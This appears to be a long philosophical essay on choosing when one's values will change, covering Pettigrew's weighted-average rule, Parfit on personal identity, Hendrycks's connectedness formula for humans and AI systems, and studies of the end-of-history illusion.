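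Pettigrew defends averaging with what he calls the principle of minimal mutilation, which is that a compromise should be no further from people's attitudes than it has to be. Suppose three friends rate going to the cinema at 3, 8 and 6, and playing darts at 6, 9 and 3. Ratings of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a bad compromise, because 6 and 4 would be closer to each friend's ratings. If we measure distance as we do on a map, the only compromises without this fault are the weighted averages. The argument doesn't settle which weighted average to use, and it assumes that all the ratings are on the same scale.

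This assumption makes a large difference. The officer's preferences would be the same if we halved all her utilities, so that police work got 4.5 and conservation 2. Police work would then score 3w + 4.5(1 − w), or 4.5 − 1.5w:

| Weight on current values (w) | Conservation | Police | Police, with the officer's utilities halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 8 | 6 | 3.75 |
| 1/6 | 8 | 8 | 4.25 |
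| 0 | 8 | 9 | 4.5 |

In the last column, police work can't be the best option even if Aneri's current values get zero weight. Before she can argue about weights, she needs a reason to accept one version of the officer's utilities over the other.

### Finding a common scale

One could try to get a common scale from extended preferences by asking Aneri to rank being herself in one situation against being the officer in another. Pettigrew doubts that people can imagine their later selves well enough to do this when it matters most, such as before becoming a parent, and he considers several other methods.

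The zero-one rule gives every self a utility of 0 for its worst possible outcome and 1 for its best. It assumes that the best outcome for each self is equally good for it, and the worst equally bad. If the two jobs are the only possibilities, Aneri now rates conservation at 1 and police work at 0, and the officer does the reverse. Conservation then scores 1 and police work scores 1 − w, so police work can never score higher, however much the officer loves her job.

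Adding more outcomes creates a different difficulty. Pettigrew imagines Michael, who keeps thinking up new horrors. Suppose Michael used to value outcomes from 0 to 10, with lemon ice cream at 4, or 0.4 on the zero-one scale. He now imagines a form of torture that he would place at −10. Torture becomes the new 0 on the zero-one scale, and ice cream rises to 14/20, or 0.7, even though thinking about torture has not made him value ice cream more.

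Another method is to find two outcomes that each have the same value for both selves. Jacob Ross proposed this for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, since rival theories may agree about the value of outcomes in which nobody's rights are violated. Two such outcomes would be enough to convert one self's values to the other's scale, just as the freezing and boiling points of water are enough to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Aneri might choose eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla, because police training won't affect her taste in ice cream.

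This fails because the utility of eating chocolate depends on what else is going on in her life. Suppose that chocolate adds 1 to any life and vanilla adds nothing, and that Aneri now thinks she is equally likely to end up in either job. Even on the scale used in the original table, eating chocolate is then worth

0.5 × (8 + 1) + 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 6.5

to her now. The officer already knows which job she has, so for her it is worth 9 + 1 = 10. If we include the job in the description of the outcome, the two selves disagree about that as well. Pettigrew concludes that there may be no outcome they value equally.

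The difference of 1 between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same. If we assume that this difference is equally large for both selves, it fixes the unit and rules out halving the officer's utilities, but it does not fix the zero point. Suppose w is 0.1, so police work scores 8.4, which is higher than conservation. If we subtract 2 from each of the officer's utilities, all the intervals stay the same, but police work now scores 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.6, which is lower than conservation.

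In most group decisions, this would not matter. A committee choosing a restaurant has the same members whichever restaurant it picks, so moving one member's zero changes every restaurant's score by the same amount. But the officer exists only if Aneri joins the police, so moving the officer's zero changes only that job's score. A fixed interval may also be hard to find. Someone who becomes an ascetic monk may stop caring about ice cream and everything else he used to enjoy.

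Pettigrew's own method, matching intervals, compares a change over time with a difference at one time. Suppose that Aneri now rates a job as a park ranger at 9 and one in a call centre at 4. After police training, she makes two judgements:

- police work has gone up in her estimation by as much as the gap she used to see between it and the ranger's job, which was 9 − 3 = 6;
- conservation work has gone down by as much as the gap she used to see between it and the call centre, which was 8 − 4 = 4.

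On her earlier scale, the officer's utility for police work must then be 3 + 6 = 9, and her utility for conservation work must be 8 − 4 = 4. These two values fix both the unit and the zero. Aneri only has to say whether one difference is as large as another, not how strong any of her desires is.

Pettigrew thinks this is reasonable to ask of people. But the officer, who is best placed to compare, has to remember how strongly she used to feel, and her new values may distort her memory. A devoted father may underestimate how much he once loved his free evenings. Aneri also needs the figures before she decides, when she can only predict what the officer would say. Still, the method explains what a common scale would mean, and rough answers may be enough. If the officer's 9 might be anything from 7 to 11, Aneri can safely choose conservation as long as w is above 3/8.

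### How much weight each self should get

Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights. One might expect him to recommend equal weights, but these make it too easy to solve problems by changing one's values. Suppose that someone lives in an oppressive society, which she rates at 2 and has always rated at 2. She can campaign for reforms, which would produce a society that all her selves rate at 4. Or she can train herself to approve of the oppression, after which she would rate it at 12. With equal weights for her past, present and future selves, the second option wins:

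(2 + 2 + 12)/3 = 5.3 against (4 + 4 + 4)/3 = 4

Pettigrew calls this conclusion monstrous. One could give no weight to selves with impermissible values, but he thinks a milder version of the problem would remain. We also criticise people for selling out when they adopt permissible values because those values are easier to satisfy.

He therefore suggests giving a self less weight the further its values are from one's current ones, counting only values that are relevant to the decision. This follows from his general idea that people may care more about selves with whom they are more closely connected. It also protects Fernando from being overruled by a fanatical later self. Suppose that Fernando gives his retired self a fixed weight of 0.2. Currently, he rates giving the money to charity at 10 and giving it to his children at 4. If his retired self rates charity at 4 and his children at u,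 then signing scores 8.8 and not signing scores 3.2 + 0.2u. His retired self could therefore get its way by caring enough about the children, since not signing wins once u is above 28. If the weight shrinks as u grows, this need not happen. (It can still happen if the weight shrinks too slowly.)

In the OUPblog post, Pettigrew himself raised the objection that this proposal is parochial. If values far from her current ones get little weight, a person will rarely choose anything that would change her values much, even when she thinks the new values would be reasonable. In his later book, he allows people to favour values close to their own but does not require it. Someone who worries about being parochial can give distant selves more weight. This answers the objection but leaves her to decide how much weight to give them.

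Closeness also depends on the common scale. The straight-line distance between Aneri's current utilities for the two jobs (8 and 3) and the officer's (4 and 9) is about 7.2. If we halve the officer's utilities, the distance falls to about 6.2. The officer then has less influence because her utilities are smaller, but deserves more weight because her values seem closer. A mistake about the scale would therefore affect the weights as well as the utilities.

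Another question is whether the values of past selves should count in a present decision. Pettigrew's character Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and express emotion through her songs. Recently she has lost all interest in this and wants to study particle physics instead. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what she wanted ten years ago.

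Derek Parfit and James Griffin suggested a counterexample to the view that only a person's present wishes count. Bill has been a proud atheist all his life, but on his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. The view implies that he should call one, which many people find hard to accept. Pettigrew thinks that Bill still has his atheist values and is only tempted to act against them. He contrasts Bill with Brenda, who converts after spending days in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is then fatally injured on her way home. Her values have changed, and few people would object to her calling a priest.

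Pettigrew's own counterexample starts with Roshni, whose grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going, but may surely let her late grandmother's wish tip the balance. Blandine's earlier selves similarly gave up time with friends to practise and study, and she would not have been offered the university place without their efforts. Pettigrew thinks she may therefore give their values some weight. He also argues that a person can be obliged to do so if she has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice by her past selves.

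Unlike the grandmother, Blandine gave up her wish. Pettigrew replies that each of Blandine's earlier selves kept its values while it existed. This reply is convincing only to someone who already thinks of a person as a series of selves. A woman who saved for years to buy a boat and then lost interest in sailing does not seem to owe her younger self a boat. But she could reasonably buy one out of loyalty to her old dream, which is enough to refute Brandt.

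Pettigrew later described these limits on the weights as something like moral duties to one's other selves. On this view, people must give some weight to their future selves, who are affected by their present decisions, and to past selves who made sacrifices for them. But he accepts that these duties do not determine exactly how much weight to give.

### Being glad or sorry afterwards

People often justify a choice by saying that they will be glad they made it. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman asked why this reasoning sounds sensible when applied to going for a run but not to some more serious decisions. Pettigrew's example is Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, the virus and the risk will be gone. But she will love whichever child she has and would not exchange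 that child for another, so if she conceives now, she will be glad she did.

Invented numbers show what Pettigrew thinks is wrong with this reasoning:

| | Conceiving now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | 2 | 8 |
| Values if she conceives now | 9 | 5 |
| Values if she waits | 4 | 9 |

The weighted average uses each future mother's rating of the child she actually has, and both ratings are 9. It doesn't use the 5 in the middle row, which is how a mother who conceived now would feel about a child she never had. The argument "I'll be glad I did it" relies on comparing that 5 with the 9 in the same row. With both future mothers' ratings at 9, Deborah's current values break the tie. Conceiving now scores 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w, and waiting scores 8w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − w, so waiting is better if her current values have any weight.

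This gives the right answer, but it depends on the two 9s being equal. If caring for a child with a tragic prognosis created a stronger bond, so that the first 9 became a 12, conceiving now would score 12 − 10w, which is higher than the score for waiting whenever w is below 1/3. That can't be right, because the risk to the child is a reason to wait however strong Deborah's bond with the child would be. It would be better to include that risk separately than to rely on her utilities to reflect it.

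Pettigrew also uses an example with no moral complications. One pill makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, while another makes him hate both, but chocolate slightly less. He can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate. He should obviously take the first, because eating something he loves is better than eating something he hates, even though only the second option gives him the flavour he will prefer.

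A choice can also lead to regret whichever way it goes. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, her book will fall short of them, and she will wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had written it. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call such choices self-frustrating. Suppose her utilities are:

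| | Writing the novel | Not writing it |
|---|---|---|
| Current values, which she keeps if she doesn't write | 7 | 4 |
| Values after writing | 3 | 5 |

Not writing scores 4, and writing scores 7w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 4w, so Cheragh should write the novel if w is above 1/4. Pettigrew sees nothing paradoxical in this. Cheragh can foresee that she will prefer the alternative without thinking that she will have chosen wrongly. If the regret itself would be painful, she can include that pain in the utilities she assigns, but it doesn't count a second time.

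### How the verdict can change

The weighted average can give different answers depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. Expected utility theory, as Pettigrew sets it out, doesn't have this problem. He illustrates the problem with a decision about adopting a girl called Sophie, who might turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert.

Suppose a man thinks Sophie is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert, and rates adopting her at 2 either way and not adopting her at 1. If he adopts her, he won't be able to tell for years which she is. Living with either kind of child would make him want the other kind, though he wouldn't realise why. He would then rate the kind he wants at 14 and the other at −10. Since he would still think the two equally likely, he would rate having adopted Sophie at 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × (−10) = 2.

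If the only outcomes he considers are adopting and not adopting, his present and future selves both rate adoption at 2, so he should adopt. But if he considers an introverted and an extroverted Sophie separately, he sees that his later self will always have the kind of child it rates at −10. If he weights the two selves equally, adoption then scores (2 − 10)/2 = −4, so he should not adopt.

Pettigrew solves this by describing outcomes in so much detail that no further detail would change the utility that any past, present or possible future self gives them. The second calculation is then the right one. This makes the rule consistent but hard to follow, because the man has to think of everything that matters to anyone he might become, including things that have never mattered to him.

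The verdict can also change over time, because a different self becomes the current one. Suppose that Fernando gives his current values a weight of 0.7 at every age, and that his retired self would rate the children at 10 and charity at 4. Today, signing scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 and not signing scores 5.8, so he signs. In retirement the scores are reversed, and he would cancel the agreement if he could. Giving each self a fixed weight, whichever self is deciding, would prevent this. Pettigrew thinks that the only principled fixed weights are equal ones, which might leave people feeling alienated from their own decisions. He prefers to let the verdict change, and denies that changing it is irrational.

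### How much guidance the rule gives

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, praises the book but doubts that the rule is much use in practice. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so Fernando can justify either decision by choosing suitable weights. Pettigrew's advice to favour selves with similar values supports signing. But Burri imagines Fernanda, whose values will change the other way. She now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, and knows that when she retires she will want to give it to charity. The same advice supports committing the money to portraits, although it seems at least reasonable for her to give more weight to her more generous later self.

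As Burri recognises, Pettigrew can accept this. He never claimed to list every consideration that bears on the weights, so he can add that morally better values deserve more weight. This would help Fernanda, but it requires a standard for judging values that comes from none of her selves. It therefore brings back part of the view that some values are correct, but only the claim that some are better than others. It would not help Aneri, since neither conformity nor self-direction is clearly the better value.

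Burri still recommends the book to people who want practical guidance, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better. Ordinary expected utility theory doesn't tell people what to want either. But people who ask how to choose between their present and future values want to know how much weight to give each, and the rule leaves them to decide most of that themselves.

### People who choose their worldviews

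*A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), by the economists Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and David Zuckerman, uses a weighting similar to Pettigrew's, but to explain how people do choose rather than how they should. In the paper's model, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. They evaluate the future partly by their current worldview and partly by the one they expect to have. A trait called mindset flexibility determines the balance, with more flexible people giving more weight to the worldview they expect.

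A simple case based on this idea shows how a moderate person can move to an extreme. Lena's outlook is 70% devoted to work and 30% to family. A life centred on work is worth 10 to someone who cares only about work, and nothing to someone who cares only about family. A life centred on family is worth 14 to someone who cares only about family, and nothing to someone who cares only about work. With her mixed outlook, Lena rates the working life at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the family life at 0.3 × 14 = 4.2. She can adopt any outlook she likes, and will then lead the life that suits it. If w is the weight she gives to her current outlook, her main options are:

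| New outlook | Life she would lead | Value to her now |
|---|---|---|
| The same as before | Work | 7 |
| Only work matters | Work | 7w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 3w |
| Only family matters | Family | 4.2w + 14(1 − w) = 14 − 9.8w |

If w is 1, Lena gains nothing by changing her values. If w is between about 0.59 and 1, she chooses to care about work as much as possible, because she is going to work hard anyway and the more she cares about work, the more her later self will appreciate that life. If w is below about 0.59, she chooses to devote herself to her family, even though she currently thinks less of that life.

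Two people who start with Lena's outlook can therefore end up with very different values because of a small difference in flexibility. A person with a w of 0.65 comes to care only about work, while one with a w of 0.55 comes to care only about family. Neither will want to change back, because each now judges the alternatives by their new values and sees no value in the other's life.

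## Whether it matters that the future self is the same person

When Aneri uses Pettigrew's weighted average, she counts only the values of her own selves. A stranger who already works for the police may love the job as much as she ever would, but she gives his values no weight. The obvious explanation is that only the officer she might become would be Aneri. Philosophers disagree about how much this should matter to her, and some doubt that she would still be the same person if her values changed enough.

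### Choosing without a theory of identity

Expected utility theory makes no use of personal identity. Price (2008) points this out in *Decisions, Decisions*, a paper on probability in quantum mechanics. If a person bets on whether a child will be happy, the bet reveals how much the child's happiness is worth to that person now, not what it will be worth to the child. Price thinks the same holds if the bet is on the happiness of the person's own later self. Creatures who never lived to see the results of their decisions could still use decision theory, just as people on their deathbeds can choose between futures they won't experience.

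Price tests this with a story about a man whose choice will affect several children and who cares only about their total happiness. The man then learns that after his death he will be reincarnated as one of them. If he will still care about the whole group, his calculation stays the same. It also stays the same if he will care only about himself, because he already knew that there would be a child with that point of view. He might start to favour the child he will become, but Price denies that rationality requires him to, since a rational agent acts on what matters to the agent now.

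Fernando can therefore decide where his pension should go without first deciding whether the pensioner will be the same person as him. Identity matters to such decisions only if it is part of what someone cares about. If Aneri wants the person living an interesting life at 45 to be her, and not just someone, she needs to know which 45-year-old would be her. In terms of centred worlds, she needs to know which individual to mark as "me".

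### What people owe themselves

Many philosophers think that rationality requires special concern for one's own future. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, discusses the Self-interest Theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would be best for themselves. It implies that they should give equal weight to every part of their future, so they should not postpone a pain if they know that this will make it much worse. On this theory, a man who has no concern for himself at 80 would be irrational to ruin his health at that age, whatever he cares about now. Price's view does not imply that he would be irrational.

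A defender of the theory has to explain why a person should care equally about all times in his own life, but not equally about all people. In the comments on the blog post *Incompletely Relative Rationality* (2005), one participant answers that he will eventually become his future self but will never become anyone else. Another replies that this only restates that one difference is between times and the other between people, and gives no reason to think that the difference between people matters more to rationality.

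Mitrouchev and Buonomo (2023), in *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*, offer another argument that identity has to come first. Economists often divide a person into a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, and side with the planner. Mitrouchev and Buonomo find this arbitrary, along with rules that favour the latest self, the earliest self or the majority of selves. They think we need a criterion for what makes John the same individual on both days before we ask whether his preferences today outrank yesterday's. If psychological relations make him the same individual, for instance, a rule based on his psychology has an advantage over one based on social norms.

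But they find no consensus on a criterion, and it is hard to see how one would help Fernando. On almost any criterion, he and the pensioner are the same person. He is unsure which wishes should count because both sets are his.

### Parfit's argument from division

Parfit thought that the Self-interest Theory owes much of its appeal to a mistake. In an early paper on personal identity, he suggested that people believe any future experience must either be theirs or not, whatever happens in between, and that this belief makes self-interest seem more rationally compelling than any moral principle. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) calls the idea behind this belief the Simple View, and prefers a Complex View on which people survive in much the way that nations do. For example, once we know how far England's people and political system continued after the Norman Conquest, we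 have no separate fact to discover about whether the old nation ended.

On the Complex View, a person's identity over time consists in bodily and psychological continuity. Parfit distinguishes psychological continuity from psychological connectedness. Connectedness comes in degrees because it depends on how many direct links, such as memories, there are between two selves. Continuity needs only an unbroken chain of such links. A woman of 70 may remember nothing of a particular day when she was 20, but her memory is continuous with that day if, on every day since, she could remember the day before.

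The argument that identity is not what matters uses an imaginary operation. Surgeons move the two halves of a woman's brain into two new bodies, and each half preserves her memories and character. Parfit then reasons as follows:

1. If only one half had survived the operation, she would have survived with it.
2. With both halves alive there are two people, so she cannot be both of them, and nothing makes her one rather than the other. She is therefore neither.
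3. Her psychological relation to each of them is just what it would have been if the other half had died.
4. So her relation to each contains everything that matters in survival, although neither of them is her.

According to the magazine profile *How To Be Good*, Parfit would not regard this as ordinary death, because the woman's memories and dispositions continue and will change and fade as usual. *Persons in Prospect* quotes him drawing a similar conclusion about a dying man with an exact replica on Mars. He thinks being destroyed and replicated is about as good as surviving normally. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) argues that the traditional conception of prudence is indefensible.

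Other philosophers have tried to preserve the link between identity and what matters. David Lewis held that if someone is going to divide, two people have shared her body from the start, so each of them survives. Mark Johnston allowed that insisting on identity might be foolish in a case as strange as division, but denied that this tells us what matters in ordinary life. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, likewise rejects the practical conclusions Parfit drew from his view of identity.

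Bernard Williams described a case that supports the view that identity matters. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but will first erase your memories and give you a different character. Most people find no comfort in these changes. They seem to fear for whoever will have their body or brain, even when very little psychological connectedness is left.

Johnston's reply seems the strongest, because one exotic example in which identity and what matters may separate does not show that identity never matters. Aneri is not going to divide, so on either view she can care about the police officer as herself. The views differ on whether she may care less about the officer just because the officer is less closely connected to her.

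### The Russian nobleman

Parfit applied the Complex View to changes of value with the example of a young nineteenth-century Russian. In several years he will inherit vast estates, which he wants to give to the peasants. In case his socialist ideals fade, he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and tells her that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

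Normally, anyone who has received a promise can release the person who made it. We make exceptions when the recipient's judgement is clouded, as when a smoker begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold. But the nobleman's judgement is clear. Parfit suggests that if his wife still feels bound, it may be because she made her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged man cannot release her on the young man's behalf. She would then be like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

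Our sympathy for the young man may have another source, however. Suppose a young reactionary made his wife promise never to let him give land to the peasants, and he later became a generous man. Few people would think she had to hold him to his earlier wish. The change of values is just as large, so if it creates a new self in one case, it does so in the other. What differs is that we approve of giving the land away. (Burri's Fernanda, who wanted to commit her pension to quirky portraits, raised a similar doubt about weighting selves by the similarity of their values.)

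Treating the two men as different selves also weakens the young man's authority over the land. He does not own it yet, and the older man will inherit it. If they were literally different people, the young man would be giving away someone else's property. Parfit himself thinks it plausible that people can bind only their present selves by promising, though they can promise to help all of another person's later selves. He also suggests that convicts may deserve less punishment if they are only weakly connected to the selves who committed the crime. If later selves are not bound by earlier promises and deserve less punishment for earlier crimes, it is unclear why earlier gifts should bind them.

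### The later self's claim to be heard

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, argues that later selves have a moral claim of their own. The philosopher Joel Feinberg said that children have a right to an open future because they cannot protect the options they will want as adults. Viganò argues that a later self is in a similar position. The present self can close off the later self's options only because it comes first in time. The later self therefore has what Viganò calls a right to an open present, which is a right to pursue whatever principles she then has.

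This still allows people to close off some options. A young athlete may train for a professional career, but she should also get enough education to do something else if she later rejects the sport. More generally, the present self must protect what people need to pursue almost any set of values, such as health, education, an adequate income and basic freedoms. The later self may then abandon plans she no longer agrees with. The present self has an equal right to pursue her own values, so neither may sacrifice the other.

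On this account, Fernando is probably allowed to sign his agreement, because it leaves him nine tenths of his pension to spend or pass on as he likes. The young nobleman is probably also allowed to give away his estates, as long as he keeps enough to live on. His later self has a claim to a decent starting point, but not to everything he will want.

Viganò's argument also offers a reason for prudence that does not depend on identity. If neglecting a later self wrongs her, it would wrong her even if she counted as someone else. *Summary of Discussion* (Dennett, 1982) records an exchange about this possibility. Parfit said that anyone who increases the total amount of suffering is open to moral criticism, whoever suffers. Harry Frankfurt and Alasdair MacIntyre preferred to appeal to values concerning oneself and to special duties like those of parents.

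### Discounting by connectedness

People usually want good things sooner rather than later, partly because they might die first. Pettigrew shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose someone would take one block of chocolate today over two in a week, even though she values the second block as much as the first. If her only reason were the risk of dying, she would have to think she had a 50% chance of dying within the week. Parfit's explanation is that she is less connected to her more distant selves and can rationally care less about them.

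To see how this works, suppose that 80 psychological links could connect Alice to her later selves. Thirty are trivial memories, such as having seen a red car, and will be gone after one period. The other fifty are lasting beliefs and traits, and 80% of them survive each period. Forty links will remain after one period and 32 after two. If her concern matches the proportion that remains, she gives a weight of 1 to the present, 0.5 to the next period and 0.4 to the one after that. She can have either 10 units of well-being in period one or 15 in period two:

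| Alice decides in | 10 units in period one | 15 units in period two |
|---|---|---|
| Period zero | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.4 × 15 = 6 |
| Period one | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 |

At first Alice prefers to wait for the 15 units. By period one she has formed new trivial memories, so the same weights apply again from that point, and she takes the 10 units instead. Strotz's planner changed his mind in the same way, but Alice has a justification for her weights. Her preference reverses because some links fade faster than others. If every link had the same 50% chance of surviving each period, the weights would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and she would choose the 10 units both times.

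Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects that such a person can lose out through her own choices. His version of Alice has more extreme weights. On Monday, a unit of well-being on Thursday is worth 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday to her, but by Tuesday it is worth only 0.2. Somebody offers her two trades:

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| What she starts with | 60 | 60 |
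| After Monday's trade, which costs 20 on Wednesday and adds 30 on Thursday | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade, which costs 40 on Thursday and adds 10 on Wednesday | 50 | 50 |

She accepts each trade because it looks good when she makes it, and ends up worse off on both days. Foreseeing Tuesday's trade doesn't help, because she will still accept it if she refuses Monday's, which would leave her with 70 and 20. By Monday's weights that is worth 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 86, less than the 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90 she gets from ending with 50 on each day. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's reasoning supports only an inefficient and arguably irrational way of discounting.

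Pettigrew first questions Ahmed's assumption that Alice must discount in the same way on every date. If her first child is born on 1 September, she will be more closely connected to the self who wakes up the next morning than she would be after an unremarkable day in March. But Pettigrew accepts that someone whose days are all much alike could discount as Parfit recommends and be open to exploitation.

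His main reply is that this does not make her irrational. He imagines that in the morning he prefers to see *Hamilton*, but in the afternoon he prefers *In the Heights*. He might pay for a *Hamilton* ticket and then pay again to exchange it for an *In the Heights* ticket he could have had for nothing. Steady preferences would have prevented this. But if he had preferred *In the Heights* all day and could choose only once, in the morning, he would have picked the show that his actual morning self liked less. No other set of preferences would serve him better in every situation.

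Pettigrew contrasts changing preferences with inconsistent beliefs. If someone's probabilities are inconsistent, some other set of probabilities would lead to better results on average however the world turned out, as measured by a single utility function. When preferences change, there is no single utility function with which to measure the results.

This works better for musicals than for well-being, since all of Alice's selves agree that 60 units on both days is better than 50. But two business partners could lose money in the same way if they took turns making trades and each cared more about their own department. We would say they had failed to cooperate, but neither would have to be irrational. Alice's loss is a different kind of failure only if Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice ought to act as one agent with one aim. That brings back the question of identity, so the possibility of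 exploitation cannot settle it. But it does give Alice a good reason to arrange for someone to stop her from trading on Tuesday.

### Becoming someone else and being replaced

The nobleman asked his wife to believe that he would cease to exist if he lost his ideals. If that were literally true, a person who preferred to have very different values in the future would be preferring that someone else take her place.

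Parfit's view does not support the literal reading. He says we can choose when to speak of a new self, as we can choose when to say medieval England ended, although the choice expresses what we believe about the change. The middle-aged nobleman still remembers his wedding, and an unbroken chain of daily links connects him to the young man. Continuity of this kind can survive almost any gradual change. If Scott Alexander's Gandhi took his pills slowly enough, each self would be closely connected to the next, and the killer at the end would still be Gandhi.

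The nobleman could test his claim by imagining a choice between execution and losing his ideals. If both would end his existence, he should be no more reluctant to die than to change. He might choose execution, as some martyrs have, but most martyrs die for their ideals and do not regard conversion as another way of dying. Proust, whom Parfit quotes, came closer to seeing such a change as literal death. He dreaded losing his friends, and dreaded even more that he would one day not mind losing them. He described this as a death of the self followed by resurrection in a different one. The man who feared becoming a boring parent would have understood this dread, but he could still look forward to being alive.

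Whether a later self counts as the same person may also depend on why we ask. If Aneri learned that the police officer would have an operation without anaesthetic, she would probably fear the pain as her own, as in Williams's example. She would expect the officer to repay her student loan, but she might not trust the officer with her plans for protecting a local wood. There is no obvious reason a single relation should explain all three attitudes.

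Aneri can find out whether she wants to become the officer by comparing two futures. In one, she trains as a police officer and her values change. In the other, she painlessly ceases to exist and a new person with the officer's character and contentment replaces her. If she ranks these equally, she wants such an officer to exist but doesn't care about being her. If she thinks the second is much worse, she cares about surviving as well. Giang, for example, wants to be more like Gail, but presumably doesn't want Gail to have his life instead of him.

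In his essay on the Makropulos case, Williams argued that a person can coherently want a future life for herself only if she would be the one living it and it is also suitably related to her present aims. Aneri may know that the officer would be her and still find nothing in the officer's life to look forward to. But the second requirement is too strict unless "suitably related" is read very broadly. A man in despair may have no aims that make his future attractive and still hope that he will come to have some.

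### A graded formula for humans and AI systems

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, turns connectedness into a general theory of what an agent should care about. Hendrycks begins with AI systems, because people can copy, pause, divide and merge them, and then applies the theory to humans. Each agent has an identity pattern, which includes its memories, traits and relationships. The value of an outcome to the agent is

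sum over all beings of [connectedness to the agent's pattern × the being's well-being]

If connectedness is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else, the view is egoism, and if it is the same for everyone, the view is utilitarianism. Hendrycks proposes something in between. In a simplified version, the pattern consists of separate pieces of information, and all the beings that carry a piece share the credit for it equally.

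Suppose a system with a well-being of 10 is the only carrier of its pattern. The sum is then 10. If someone makes an exact copy that is equally well off, each has a connectedness of 0.5 and the sum is still 10, so neither making the copy nor deleting it changes the sum. Parfit's division is likewise as good as ordinary survival, at least at first. Once the copies have had different experiences, deleting either would destroy something unique. An update that adds skills and preserves the system's memories and character counts as growth, while one that overwrites them counts as replacement. Hendrycks draws the same distinction for a person who abandons her deepest values for money. She may be better off afterwards, but less of the benefit goes to the self who made the choice.

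Hendrycks also estimates how connected a typical person is to their own current self (0.577), a spouse (0.093), an only child (0.085) and a best friend (0.020). A close AI companion would get 0.070 if it were sentient. Hendrycks calls the numbers illustrative, since they rest on informed guesses about how much time people share and how fast memories fade.

Aneri still needs a common scale for well-being to use the formula. If she has one, and the conservation officer would be fully connected to her, she should join the police if the police officer's connectedness is above 8/9, because 9 × 8/9 = 8. Her present rating of police work, 3, doesn't appear in this calculation, so her objection to the job counts only to the extent that changing her values makes the officer less connected to her. It is also unclear how much less connected the officer would be, because Hendrycks leaves open which information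 should count. The nobleman kept nearly all his memories and habits, so most of the information in his pattern survived, but he thought his ideals mattered more than the rest.

The formula also does not show that agents must care in this way. Hendrycks predicts that highly capable AI systems will come to do so, but if Price is right, an agent that cared about something else could be just as rational.

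Sharing the credit also has a strange consequence. Hendrycks hopes that a long shared history with particular people would give an AI system a reason to protect them, because part of its pattern would live in them. Suppose that such a system has a well-being of 10 and its human companion has 4. The system alone carries half of its pattern, and both of them carry the other half. Its connectedness to itself is then 0.75 and its connectedness to the companion is 0.25, so the sum is

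0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5

If the companion died or forgot everything it shared with the system, the system would get all the credit and the sum would rise to 10. Hendrycks could reply that a second carrier protects the pattern in case the system fails, and that the companion may remember things the system does not. But then the system's reason to protect an unhappy companion would be the companion's value as a backup or the memories only the companion has, and their shared memories would count against protecting it.

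## Experiments on how people and language models rate changes to themselves

Psychologists have asked people how closely connected they are to their later selves, which Hendrycks had to guess. They have also asked people how much they expect to change and how much money they would give up for the person they will be in a year.

### How much people expect to change

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older reported changing over the last ten. In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. Some then gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the rest gave the ratings they expected to give ten years later. A typical 30-year-old predicted less change by 40 than a typical 40-year-old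 reported since 30. The same pattern appeared for personality traits (7,519 people) and for favourites, including music, food and best friends (7,130 people). The gap was largest for values, with a beta coefficient of −0.46, compared with −0.14 for personality and −0.19 for favourites, where 0 would mean no gap.

Jarrett (2013), in *“The end of history illusion” illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories instead of measuring actual change, so the older people might have exaggerated how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly checked this against 3,808 Americans who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the Americans' two tests agreed at 0.52. The study's own participants averaged 0.51 for the change they remembered and 0.65 for the change they predicted, so they seem to have remembered about the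 right amount of change and predicted too little. But the two groups filled in different questionnaires. The results on favourites are better evidence against Jarrett's objection, since few people misremember who their best friend was.

A harder problem is that a perfect forecaster could produce the same gap. Suppose someone thinks that each of her five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. Her best guess for each one is "same", so she gives that answer five times, even though she expects two of them to change. Ten years later, people like her will report two changes on average. A similar thing happens with traits that might go either up or down. The researchers therefore asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, as a person. The gap appeared again, which is some evidence that people do underestimate change.

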